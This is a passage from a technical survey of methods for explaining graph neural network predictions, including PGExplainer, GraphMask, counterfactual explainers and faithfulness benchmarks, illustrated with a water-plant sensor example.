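A plant with 50 sensors and a new reading every five seconds produces 600 forecasts a minute. Training a new mask for each of them is slow. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, train a single small network that produces masks for many predictions. Their method, PGExplainer, scores the edge between nodes *i* and *j* in the prediction for node *v* as

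$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}_\Psi\big([z_i;\ z_j;\ z_v]\big)$$

where $z_i$, $z_j$ and $z_v$ are the final representations that the GNN computes for the three nodes. The MLP is an ordinary neural network whose weights Ψ are the same for every edge and every prediction. Once it is trained, one pass over the edges explains a new prediction. PGExplainer masks only edges. Luo, Cheng and colleagues leave features out because explaining them is much the same in a GNN as in other neural networks, where researchers have already studied it extensively.

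During training, PGExplainer turns each score into a random mask value:

$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \varepsilon - \log(1 - \varepsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature τ sets how close the mask values come to 0 or 1. An edge with a score of 2 gets a mask value above one half in 88% of draws. If ε is 0.1, the edge's value is 0.45 at a temperature of 1 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.1. The low temperature makes the mask act almost like a real deletion but still lets the software compute slopes. According to Xiong and colleagues, such nearly binary masks reduce the problem of "introduced evidence", in which fractional values add information that was not in the original graph.

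Luo, Cheng and colleagues report that PGExplainer produces explanations up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, with accuracy up to 13.0% higher for predictions about nodes and 24.7% higher for predictions about whole graphs. The speed has held up better than the accuracy. The 2020 survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* and a separate reproduction study both found that PGExplainer fell short of its original results. *DEGREE* (2023), which proposes a competing method, reports that training PGExplainer on one benchmark took as long as about 180 explanations by GNNExplainer, but that each explanation was then about 46 times faster. The time saved would exceed the training time within minutes at a plant that needs an explanation of every forecast, but might not at one that needs only a few explanations a month.

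### Removing messages layer by layer

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, object that fitting a mask to each prediction can lead to what they call hindsight bias. The search starts from a known prediction, so it can find a small subgraph that happens to produce that prediction even if the network relied on much more.

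Their method, GraphMask, has a gate *z* for every edge in every layer. An open gate (*z* = 1) leaves the message $m_{u,v}$ from node *u* to node *v* unchanged, and a closed gate (*z* = 0) replaces it with a learned baseline *b*:

$$\tilde{m}_{u,v}^{(k)} = z_{u,v}^{(k)}\, m_{u,v}^{(k)} + \big(1 - z_{u,v}^{(k)}\big)\, b^{(k)}$$

The index *k* identifies the layer, so GraphMask can keep the message from pipe to tank in one layer and drop it in the other. GraphMask replaces a dropped message with a baseline because networks work badly when the number of neighbours changes. If a baseline replaced the pump's message, the pipe in the averaging network would still average three values, instead of the two that would remain if the message were simply removed.

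In GraphMask, a small network determines whether each gate opens. Its inputs are the states of the two nodes and the message between them at that point in the computation, so it has no access to the final prediction. PGExplainer's mask network, by contrast, receives the final representations. GraphMask is trained over a whole dataset to close as many gates as possible while keeping the output within a set tolerance of the original.

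Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested for hindsight bias with a task whose solution they knew. A central node has 6 to 12 neighbours, each edge has a colour, and a one-layer network must predict whether one colour, such as black, is more common than another, such as blue. The network was right every time. It has to count every black and blue edge to do this, so a faithful explanation should contain all of those edges and no others. Precision is the share of edges marked by the explanation method that are black or blue, recall is the share of black and blue edges that it marked, and F1 combines the two.

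| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search for the smallest subset | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each prediction | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, trained across the dataset | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

In a graph with four black edges and three blue ones, GNNExplainer can keep a single black edge, because one black edge and no blue ones still give the prediction "more black". The exhaustive search did just as badly, so better optimisation would not help. GraphMask also did poorly when the researchers fitted it to each prediction separately. Most of its advantage therefore comes from training across the dataset rather than from the gates.

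They found a similar pattern in a three-layer network that answers questions about sets of documents. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, most of them in the bottom layer, and accuracy fell by 0.4%. GNNExplainer assigned the bottom layer only 4.3% of its total score. When the researchers removed that layer's messages, accuracy fell by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer. This supports GraphMask's explanation, although no one knows the full correct explanation for a network of that kind.

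Another of Schlichtkrull and colleagues' networks, which labels the roles of words in a sentence, has its own learned gates, which multiply every message by a number between 0 and 1. These numbers are not a reliable measure of importance, because a message with a small gate value could still be essential. When they dropped the messages with unusually low gate values, 42% of all edges, the F1 score fell by 16.1%. GraphMask dropped 96% of the messages in the same network, and the score fell by 0.62%.

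### Substitute models

Engineers can also explain a prediction by approximating the network with a model simple enough to understand, rather than masking parts of its computation. This substitute only has to match the network near that prediction. To build it, they alter the input many times, record the network's output each time, and fit the substitute to these input-output pairs.

For the two gauges, the simplest substitute is linear. Switching each gauge on and off gives four cases, and the network outputs 0 when both are off and 1 in the other three. The best linear fit is

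$$\hat{F} = 0.25 + 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

The coefficients of 1/2 agree with the Shapley values, but the substitute model is off by 0.25 in all four cases. For the real input, with both gauges on, it gives a probability of 1.25, which is impossible. No linear model can express "either one is enough", so an engineer should check how well the substitute fits before interpreting its coefficients.

*Quantifying uncertainty in graph neural network explanations* classifies GraphLIME and PGM-Explainer as substitute-model methods. GraphLIME, by Huang and colleagues, fits a substitute model to the features and predictions of the nodes around the target and selects a few features that account for the predictions. Unlike the linear fit above, it can capture nonlinear relations. It returns only features, not nodes or edges, so in the plant it could identify a type of reading but not the pump.

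PGM-Explainer uses a Bayesian network as the substitute: a diagram in which arrows connect variables that depend on each other, with a table of probabilities for each variable. According to *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, PGM-Explainer perturbs the input around the target, records the predictions, discards what is irrelevant, and fits a Bayesian network to the rest. For the gauges, the table would have one row for each combination of on and off, and would show directly that flow is certain unless both are off. A 2022 survey, also titled *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, considers this ability to show dependencies the method's distinguishing strength, and the large amount of computation needed to learn Bayesian networks its weakness.

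In *PGM-Explainer* (2020), ten people rated explanations from 0 to 10 by how important the highlighted nodes seemed to the prediction. They rated PGM-Explainer's choices higher than those of a gradient method and a version of Shapley values. The paper infers that PGM-Explainer's nodes are more intuitive and might also matter more to the network. The ratings show that people found the nodes more plausible, but they are no evidence that the nodes matter more to the network, because the raters could not see what it used. The test left out GNNExplainer because the network did not accept fractional edges.

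### Counterfactuals, and sufficient against necessary

Surveys of the field, as Yáñez-Romero, Montoyo and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Graph*, summarise them, distinguish factual methods, which look for what produced a result, from counterfactual methods, which look for a change that would alter it. CF-GNNExplainer, by Lucic and colleagues (2022), is the classic counterfactual method for GNNs. It looks for the fewest edges whose deletion changes the predicted class. In symbols, it searches for a set *R* of edges that solves

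$$\min_{R} |R| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(G \setminus R) \neq f(G)$$

where $G \setminus R$ is the graph without those edges. Like GNNExplainer, it makes the search manageable by learning a mask, but the loss now pushes the prediction away from the original class and penalises each deletion.

Suppose the two-layer averaging network labels the tank "high" when its value is above 4. The value is 4.33, so the label is "high". Deleting the edge between pump and pipe lowers the value to 3.83, and deleting the edge between pipe and tank lowers it to 3, so either deletion changes the label. Deleting the edge between tank and outlet raises the value to 5.25, so the label stays the same. The smallest counterfactual therefore deletes a single edge, but two different edges qualify, and a method that returns only one gives an incomplete picture.

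An explanation is sufficient if it preserves the prediction when everything else is gone. It is necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation itself is gone. As *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out, GNNExplainer's objective captures sufficiency. CF-GNNExplainer tests for necessity. The two can give opposite answers about the same sensors:

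| | Either gauge is enough | Both gauges are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest part that keeps the prediction | One gauge | Both gauges |
| Smallest removal that changes the prediction | Both gauges | One gauge |

Discussions of masks often confuse necessity with sufficiency. Luo, Cheng and colleagues justify their objective by arguing that an edge is important if removing it greatly changes the prediction, and Ying and colleagues give a similar example. This reasoning concerns necessity, but both methods optimise for sufficiency. When either of two gauges is enough to produce the prediction, the mask keeps one, even though removing that one alone would not change the prediction.

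Whether a necessary or a sufficient set is more useful depends on the decision. A maintenance crew about to disconnect a gauge needs a test of necessity, to learn whether the prediction would hold without it. An operator who wants to check the prediction against a few trustworthy sensors needs a sufficient set. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency* proposes optimising for both at once. *Rethinking Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Non-parametric Subgraph Matching* (2023) describes another approach, which minimises the information left in the graph after the explanation is removed. If two gauges were interchangeable, this would force both into the explanation.

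Neither property guarantees faithfulness. In the colour-counting task, one black edge was sufficient, but the network had counted seven edges. When black leads by four to three, deleting one black edge ties the count and changes the answer, so the smallest counterfactual also contains only one of the seven edges.

### BA-Shapes and the first comparison with attention

To compare methods, Ying and colleagues built graphs in which they knew which edges determined each label. The best known, BA-Shapes, starts with 300 nodes in a Barabási–Albert graph, a type of random graph in which a few nodes have very many neighbours. The researchers attached 80 "houses" of five nodes each to random nodes and then added random edges. A network must classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. The correct explanation for a node in a house is that house.

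Each method scores every edge, and the test measures how well the scores separate house edges from the rest. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen house edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge from the rest. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid work the same way, but with six-node rings and three-by-three grids, respectively, attached to a tree.

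Ying and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with gradients and with attention. GNNExplainer and the gradient method explained the same trained network. The attention method required a network that computes attention weights, so the researchers trained a separate graph attention network (GAT) on the same data. An edge has a different attention weight in each layer, and they noted that it is not obvious which to use. They scored each edge by its average weight over all layers.

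*Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (2021) and *DEGREE* reprint scores from this comparison:

| Method | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, averaged over layers | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.612 or 0.667 |
| Gradients | 0.882 | 0.905 | 0.667 or 0.612 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.875 |

The two papers report the same two baseline scores on Tree-Grid but assign them to opposite baselines. In both, GNNExplainer's lead over the weaker baseline matches the 43.0% that Ying and colleagues report as their largest gain.

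Attention came last on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, but it was well above chance. Some of that success may have little to do with what the network learned. The attention weights across a node's neighbours sum to one, so each weight tends to be larger when there are fewer neighbours. In BA-Shapes, house nodes have two or three neighbours within their house, while nodes in the base graph have at least nine on average, judging by the dataset's edge count. A network that weighted all neighbours equally would therefore tend to give house edges higher scores.

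The averaging also put attention at a disadvantage. Ying and colleagues criticise attention weights for being the same whichever node's prediction is being explained. In the plant, the edge from pipe to tank would have the same score whether the explanation was for the tank or the outlet. In a two-layer network, the second-layer weight from pump to pipe affects only the pipe's final value, which the tank's prediction never uses, yet it makes up half of the pump-to-pipe edge's average. The experiment thus shows that one crude summary of attention, taken from a different network from the one the other methods explained, did worse than those methods.

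The ranking of the other two methods is not stable either. In *DEGREE*'s run, GNNExplainer scored 0.832 on BA-Shapes and 0.862 on Tree-Cycles, below the reprinted scores for gradients but above those for attention. *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reported 0.999 on BA-Shapes for its own method, so the test can no longer separate the best methods. Planted shapes are also an imperfect standard, since a network may use something other than the shape to make its prediction. *Perturb More, Trap More* (2020) found that even random scores did reasonably well on Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid.

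### Noise in place of masks

A further problem with soft masks is that most GNNs learn from graphs in which an edge is either present or absent. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell graphs with a planted house shape from graphs with a planted ring, and then changed the edge weights. Accuracy was high only while all weights stayed near 1. In one example, the network classified the original graph correctly but misclassified it when the edges of the planted shape had a weight of 0.9 and the other edges 0.3, even though this mask favours exactly the right edges.

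Chen, Ni and colleagues respond by retraining a copy of the network on weighted graphs and explaining the copy. They prove that the copy and the original share an explanation if both are nearly as accurate as possible and each prediction has a unique explanation. Two redundant gauges violate the uniqueness condition, so the copy could rely on one gauge while the original relies on the other.

In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) keep the original network but change how they disturb it. They trace part of the problem to the size of the messages. Halving a message reduces its squared length to a quarter, and halving every message in a three-layer linear network would reduce the output to an eighth of its size. The prediction may then change because the signal is weak, even if the masked edges carried no useful information. They confirmed this by masking graphs according to the known correct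 explanation. The network's internal representations still shifted, and they shrank more with depth.

NICE mixes each message *m* with random noise **ε** of the same length:

$$\tilde{m} = \sqrt{\rho}\; m + \sqrt{1 - \rho}\; \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The message is intact at ρ = 1 and pure noise at ρ = 0. The noise points in a random direction, so on average it neither adds to the message nor cancels it. As ρ falls and noise replaces the message's content, the expected squared length therefore stays at ρ‖*m*‖² + (1 − ρ)‖*m*‖² = ‖*m*‖².

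NICE then learns one value of ρ per edge, restoring as little as possible while keeping the probability of the original class from falling. Because each run draws new noise, the loss includes the average fall in log-probability and its variation between runs. The learned values show how much of each message to restore, not how much each edge contributes. To measure contribution, NICE moves from pure noise to the learned values in small steps and adds up each edge's effect on the loss, much as integrated gradients do between a baseline and an input.

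Luo, Yin and colleagues report average improvements of 8.67% in recall and 7.57% in AUC over the best competing method across eight benchmarks. Their results also reverse the old ranking of gradients and GNNExplainer, with plain gradients sixth overall by F1 score and GNNExplainer eighth. On the task of finding benzene rings in molecules, gradients score 47.3, a random baseline 30.8 and GNNExplainer 25.9.

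All eight tasks classify whole graphs, so it is unknown whether the gains carry over to a prediction for a single node. Noise is also a choice of baseline, and a message of normal length in a random direction may be as unlike the messages the network processed in training as a message that is too short.

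## How can we tell whether an explanation is faithful?

GNNExplainer did better than gradient-based methods on BA-Shapes but worse at finding benzene rings in molecules. The results differ partly because the researchers used different tests. Researchers judge faithfulness either by deleting parts of the input and watching the output, or by building tasks whose right answer they know in advance. Both approaches can rank methods wrongly.

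### Fidelity and sparsity

Fidelity measures come in pairs. One deletes the explanation from the graph, and the other keeps the explanation and deletes everything else. For a classifier *f*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, define them as

$$Fid^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\Big(\mathbb{1}[f(G_i) = y_i] - \mathbb{1}[f(G_i \setminus S_i) = y_i]\Big)$$

$$Fid^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\Big(\mathbb{1}[f(G_i) = y_i] - \mathbb{1}[f(S_i) = y_i]\Big)$$

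where $S_i$ is the part of the graph $G_i$ that the explanation marks, $y_i$ is the correct class, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the marked part matters, deleting it should spoil many correct answers, so a high Fid⁺ is good. If the marked part is enough by itself, keeping only that part should spoil few, so a low Fid⁻ is good. *BAGEL* makes the same two comparisons with predicted probabilities and calls them comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For a forecast *F*, one can use the size of the change: |*F*(*G*) − *F*(*G* \ *S*)| and |*F*(*G*) − *F*(*S*)|.

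Suppose a plant has five sensors, including the two redundant pump gauges, and the forecast is again min(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, 1). Both gauges read 1, and deleting a sensor sets its reading to 0.

| Explanation | Fid⁺ (high is good) | Fid⁻ (low is good) | Share of sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gauge | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Both gauges | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| All five sensors | 1 | 0 | 100% |
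| One unrelated sensor | 0 | 1 | 20% |

Marking one gauge does well on Fid⁻ but badly on Fid⁺, because the other gauge takes over. Marking both gauges does well on both measures, but so does marking all five sensors, which tells an operator nothing. Researchers therefore also report the size of an explanation, which they call sparsity. Funke, Rathee and colleagues define it as the number of non-zero elements. That works for hard masks, which either keep an element or drop it. A soft mask gives almost every element some weight, so *BAGEL* scales the weights to add up to 1 and computes their entropy:

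$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 1 when the weight is split equally between the two gauges and 2.32 when it is split equally among all five sensors. The sparser explanation has the lower entropy.

Deletion tests can disagree even within one benchmark. *BAGEL* includes a measure called RDT-Fidelity, which replaces the unmarked features with random values from the data and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. On Cora, a dataset of scientific papers linked by citations, GNNExplainer scored 0.71 with a graph convolutional network, while plain gradients scored 0.15, the same as an empty explanation. On film reviews converted into graphs of words, gradients did better. Keeping only the nodes that GNNExplainer marked lowered the predicted probability by 0.56 on average, against 0.02 for gradients. *BAGEL* suggests that GNNExplainer did badly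 there because it learns an edge mask and a feature mask together, but the test used only the edge mask. The method Zorro scored highest on Cora, at 0.97, and its creators also proposed RDT-Fidelity and wrote *BAGEL*.

### Graphs the network has never seen

Deleting nodes or edges can produce an input unlike any in the training data, as a badly chosen baseline can. The water plant network's training data, for example, included no tank without a pipe. If deleting the pipe raises the forecast from 4.3 to 9, the pipe's data may have mattered, or the network may just behave erratically on such an unfamiliar graph. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem.

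Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, found signs of it in a network that classifies molecules as toxic or non-toxic. When they kept only the fragment of a toxic molecule identified as the explanation, the network's internal representation of that fragment was closer to those of non-toxic molecules. The network then classified it as non-toxic, even though it was a valid toxic fragment.

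They also scored three artificial explanations: Truth marks the edges known to be correct, Random marks edges by chance, and Inverse marks exactly the wrong ones. A sound measure should put Truth first and Inverse last. Their faithfulness score is 1 when the explanation alone gives the same probability as the whole graph. Truth scored about 0.5 on every dataset with known answers except one. Random came first on a dataset with planted shapes, and Inverse came first on a dataset of handwritten digits. The rankings also changed when they set edge weights to zero instead of removing the edges.

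Inverse is a useful control because deleting edges that carry no information should leave accuracy unchanged. Any fall in accuracy therefore comes from the unfamiliar graphs that the deletions create. Amara and colleagues saw such a fall on two datasets.

### Retraining on the damaged graphs

GInX-Eval deals with this by letting the network get used to the deletions. It computes explanations for every graph in a dataset, removes the highest-scoring 10% of the marked edges, continues training the network on the reduced graphs and measures its accuracy on reduced test graphs. It then repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on. The score after removing a fraction *t* is

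$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \mathrm{accuracy}(t)$$

and a second score tests whether the most important edges come first:

$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t = 0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1 - t)\,\big[\mathrm{GInX}(t + 0.1) - \mathrm{GInX}(t)\big]$$

A 30-point drop in accuracy adds 0.30 to EdgeRank if it happens in the first step, but only 0.06 if it happens in the last.

On graphs that contain either a house or a grid, the procedure ranked the three artificial explanations correctly. Accuracy fell sharply once 10% of the edges had been removed under Truth, began to fall after 20% under Random, and did not fall under Inverse. Amara and colleagues then compared real methods on six datasets for classifying whole graphs. Gradient methods and occlusion, which had mostly beaten GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer on ordinary fidelity, scored lowest under this procedure on every dataset but one. Integrated gradients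 and occlusion did no better than random marking.

An explanation that scores no better than random may still be correct, because on most of the datasets the correct edges did not clearly beat random ones either. Informative edges are often correlated, so removing a few at random can lower accuracy as much as removing the right ones. Redundancy can also hide an important edge. If the network uses only the first pump gauge and that gauge is deleted, the network can learn to use the second with further training, and accuracy stays the same. GInX-Eval therefore measures how much information only the deleted edges hold, which may differ from how much the original network relied on them.

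Zheng and colleagues describe another problem with retraining, which is that the pattern of deletions can reveal the answer. Other researchers had already found this problem in ROAR, an earlier method for images. If an explanation method always marks the pump's edge when the pump is on and the outlet's edge when it is off, a retrained network can learn the pump's state from which edge is missing. A good explanation would then get a bad score. GInX-Eval also continues training on graphs cut according to the explanations, so it could have the same problem.

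### Deleting less

Robust fidelity, a measure for GNNs, leaves the network alone and makes the deletions smaller. It removes a random fraction α⁺ of the marked elements, repeats this with new random choices and averages the results. As Zheng and colleagues write it,

$$RFid^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big(\mathbb{1}[f(G_i) = y_i] - P\big(f(\chi^{+}(G_i)) = y_i\big)\Big)$$

where χ⁺ is the random removal and *P* is the probability that the answer is still right afterwards. RFid⁻ does the same with a fraction α⁻ of the unmarked elements. If α⁺ is 0.1, an explanation with 20 edges loses two at a time, so the graph stays close to the original. If both fractions are 1, the measures are the same as ordinary fidelity.

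However, small deletions are bad at detecting backups. If an explanation marks both pump gauges and α⁺ is 0.5, each trial removes one gauge, the forecast stays at 1, and the score is 0. Ordinary Fid⁺ gives the same explanation a score of 1. Zheng and colleagues raise two other objections to robust fidelity: a network may be unreliable even after a slight change, and a fixed fraction of a very large explanation is still a large deletion.

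F-Fidelity combines small deletions with extra training. It continues training the network on inputs with up to a fraction β of their elements removed at random. These deletions don't depend on any explanation, so their pattern can't reveal the answer to the network, and the same retrained network can be used to evaluate every explanation method. F-Fidelity then computes robust fidelity, removing at most the same fraction β of the input. With 50 sensors, 12 readings each and β = 0.1, the limit is 60 readings. If an explanation marks 200 readings, α⁺ = 0.5 would remove 100 of them, but the limit reduces this to 60.

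Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by adding increasing amounts of random error to an explanation method, so that they knew how the resulting versions should rank. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures on images, time series and text. They also show that a faithful method's score stays flat over certain ranges of explanation size, and that these ranges can be used to work out the true size. They did not test F-Fidelity on graphs, and they used time series only for classification, so it is unclear how well it would work for graph forecasts. The test also requires a good starting method, since random errors would not make a useless explanation much worse.

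### Tasks with known answers

Researchers can also create the data themselves, so that they know what determines each label. Baldassarre and Azizpour, in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), simulated people who are sick, healthy or immune. A sick person infects a neighbour unless the neighbour is immune or the link is "virtual". The network predicts everyone's state one step later, and a correct explanation of a new infection should identify the sick neighbour and the link. In one example, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, found the sick neighbour but gave the link very little importance. Baldassarre and Azizpour call the results of layer-wise relevance propagation more natural, which is a judgement about plausibility.

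Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer published the better-known Infection benchmark in 2021. Some nodes of a random graph are infected, and the network predicts how far each node is from the nearest infected one. The correct explanation is the shortest path between the two. Shin and colleagues used a version with 5,000 nodes and tested only those with one correct path, as Faber and colleagues had advised, which left 1,057 nodes for a two-layer network. When there is only one shortest path, no other route can carry the signal to the target in as few layers.

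Even here the correct answer can be disputed. The answer for a node two steps from an infection also depends on its neighbours being healthy, since an infected neighbour would have changed the answer to one step. Longa and colleagues use a modified version that accounts for such absences in one class. For a node with no infection within two steps, the explanation they count as correct contains every path of up to two steps leading to it. Xiong and colleagues instead compared walks with the chain of infection recorded by their simulation. Infection in that simulation is partly random, so the recorded chain may be one of several that were equally likely, and the network cannot determine which one happened. Their comparison tests whether the explanation matches what caused the infection, not what the network used.

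Faber and colleagues' paper, *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, mainly criticises tests that use planted answers. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* summarises the argument as being that a trained network may not use the planted pattern. Suppose every graph contains either a house or a grid. A network can look only for grids and use a learned constant to answer "house" by default. A faithful explanation of "house" would then contain no house, so the test would count it as wrong.

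A method can also score well without examining the network, for example by marking the nearest neighbours when the planted pattern is always next to the target node. And if the network performs poorly, a bad score may reflect the network's training instead of the explanation method. Faber and colleagues built three benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation, to avoid these problems.

GInX-Eval proposes its procedure as a way to check planted answers, but in the house-and-grid case the procedure can't show whether the original network used both shapes. Removing the planted shapes from every graph would lower accuracy even if the original network had looked only for grids.

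*BAGEL* tries to make sure that the network uses the planted evidence. It links each paper that a network has misclassified to ten training papers from its true class, then retrains the network. On Cora, this corrected 79 of 88 errors by a graph convolutional network. *BAGEL* explains only the corrected predictions, since the change suggests that the network uses the new links. GNNExplainer's 20 highest-scoring nodes included 84% of the planted neighbours, compared with 46% for gradients and 32% for integrated gradients. However, the network may not have used all ten links, so a method that finds only six could still be faithful.

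### Known answers in chemistry

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, apply the idea to 50,000 real molecules. The seven tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus, any halogen, indole (a double-ring structure), any of a list of patterns that interfere with laboratory tests, more than four rings, and any ring of more than six atoms. Because simple rules determine the labels, the researchers know which atoms matter.

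They then replaced those atoms with carbon to check whether their best network relied on them. Its F1 score fell from 99.8 to 0 for boron, from 99.9 to 0.9 for phosphorus and from 99.3 to 8.6 for indole. For the patterns that disturb laboratory tests, it fell only from 94.0 to 39.6, so the network probably used other information as well. They did not run this check on the ring tasks.

B-XAIC also includes molecules in which the pattern is absent. In a molecule without boron, for example, no atom matters more than another, so a good explanation should give all atoms similar scores. Proszewska and colleagues count an explanation of such a molecule as correct if no atom's score is an outlier by a standard statistical rule. When the pattern is present, they use AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows averages over the seven tasks.

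| Method | Pattern absent: share without outliers | Pattern present: AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Gradients | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Gradient times input | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Gradient methods are the best at locating a pattern that exists, but they also highlight atoms in about half or more of the cases where there is no pattern. In a monitoring system, they would point to particular sensors when none stands out. The two columns have to be read together, because a method that gave every atom the same score would get 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

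The gradients may describe the network correctly despite their low scores in the first column. Proszewska and colleagues explain these scores by noting that the network's output remains more sensitive to some atoms than to others even when none is relevant. If so, the gradients are wrong only when judged against the rule that produced the labels. They also acknowledge that they can't fully guarantee that the network relies only on the intended atoms. All seven tasks involve classifying whole graphs, so none resembles a forecast for one node.

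### A benchmark without known answers

Nerini and colleagues do without known answers and also cover numerical predictions. Their 2026 framework compares eight methods on ten tasks, with about two million explanations of two-layer networks. One of its measures, pertinence, deletes edges in the order of their scores and compares the output at each step with the output after deletions in random order:

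$$\mathrm{Pertinence} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[C_{\mathrm{del}}(k) < C_{\mathrm{rand}}(k)\big]$$

*C*(*k*) is the output after *k* deletions, and the score is an average over many random orders. A useless ranking should score about 0.5, or less if there are many ties, since ties count as failures. For features, the procedure replaces values with those of a reference node that has a different prediction, instead of deleting them. Another measure, effective compactness, is the number of changes needed to flip the predicted class or move a numerical output past a threshold, up to 100.

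The results for predicting a number for one node are the closest to a sensor forecast:

| Method | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, edges | Changes needed, features | Changes needed, edges | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.90 | 1.00 | 7.0 | 24.5 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.90 | 1.00 | 7.3 | 24.9 | 0.93 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.75 | 0.74 | 20.5 | 37.0 | 0.02 |
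| Gradients | 0.57 | 0.57 | 21.8 | 32.6 | 0.03 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.48 | 30.9 | 40.7 | 2.44 |
| GraphMask | 0.53 | 0.48 | 34.7 | 56.3 | 7.89 |

Nerini and colleagues recommend gradient times input as the default and advise against GraphMask, although it did best in the colour-counting task. They consider integrated gradients worth the extra time only when speed doesn't matter.

The margin for numerical predictions may partly come from the measure, pertinence, which counts only the steps at which the output is lower than in the random order. Deleting a sensor that was lowering the forecast raises the output, so an explanation that ranks this sensor highly scores worse even if the sensor matters a lot. This favours methods with signed scores, which can rank the sensors that raise the forecast first, over GNNExplainer, whose masks have no sign. One of the two datasets for this task is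 synthetic, and Nerini and colleagues warn that their findings on numerical predictions might not generalise. They left out PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP, which did not meet their requirements. Their software is proprietary, so others can't easily repeat the benchmark.

Amara and colleagues advise against gradient methods, while Nerini and colleagues recommend two of them. They measured different things, since GInX-Eval retrains the network after each deletion and pertinence tests the network as it is. Pertinence is more relevant to an operator who wants to know what the network in use relied on. However, it deletes edges without retraining, so the network is again tested on unfamiliar graphs. Comparing the results with random deletions reduces this problem, because those produce unfamiliar graphs too, but the unfamiliarity may not affect the network's predictions equally in both cases.

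### Stability

An operator may also ask whether the same alarm would get the same explanation tomorrow. Nerini and colleagues explain one prediction twice, scale both lists of edge scores to length 1 and compute

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_2 \rVert_2$$

Six of their eight methods involve no randomness and score exactly 1. GNNExplainer's edge scores average between 0.96 and 0.99 across the four types of task, and GraphMask's between 0.80 and 0.89. An average of 0.96 could mean small differences in every pair of masks or a complete switch in one pair out of 20, because two masks that each keep a different pump gauge score 0.29. Even a perfect score doesn't show faithfulness, because a method that always marked the same sensor would also score 1.

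A small change in the input can alter an explanation even when the explanation method has no randomness. If both gauges rise from 0.49 to 0.51, the forecast min(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, 1) goes from 0.98 to 1, but each gauge's gradient drops from 1 to 0. The gradient is right both times, because the slope changes. *BAGEL* adds that tests of this kind are difficult because a random change to the graph may alter part of the explanation itself even if the prediction stays the same, and there is no principled way to choose the changes. Someone with access to the graph may also tamper with it to alter an explanation. Li, Geisler and colleagues examine this threat in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*.

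Retraining the network can change explanations much more. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained networks to distinguish two kinds of random graph, each with 300 nodes. One kind links random pairs of nodes. The other is the Barabási–Albert graph from BA-Shapes, in which a few nodes have many links. Each node had four features: its number of links, the average number of links among its neighbours, how densely its neighbours are connected to each other, and its core number, which measures how deep it lies in a well-connected part of the graph.

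Every neural network reached 100% accuracy. The two kinds of graph differ mainly in how their links are distributed, so the researchers expected GNNExplainer to rank a node's number of links first. It often ranked the neighbours' average number of links or the core number as high or higher. The ranking changed with the type of neural network, the number of layers, the size of the representations and even the random seed, which sets the starting point of training. Only the density of connections among neighbours consistently scored low. The researchers found similar variation when they trained neural networks to classify randomly rewired versions of four real networks, including US airports and the internet.

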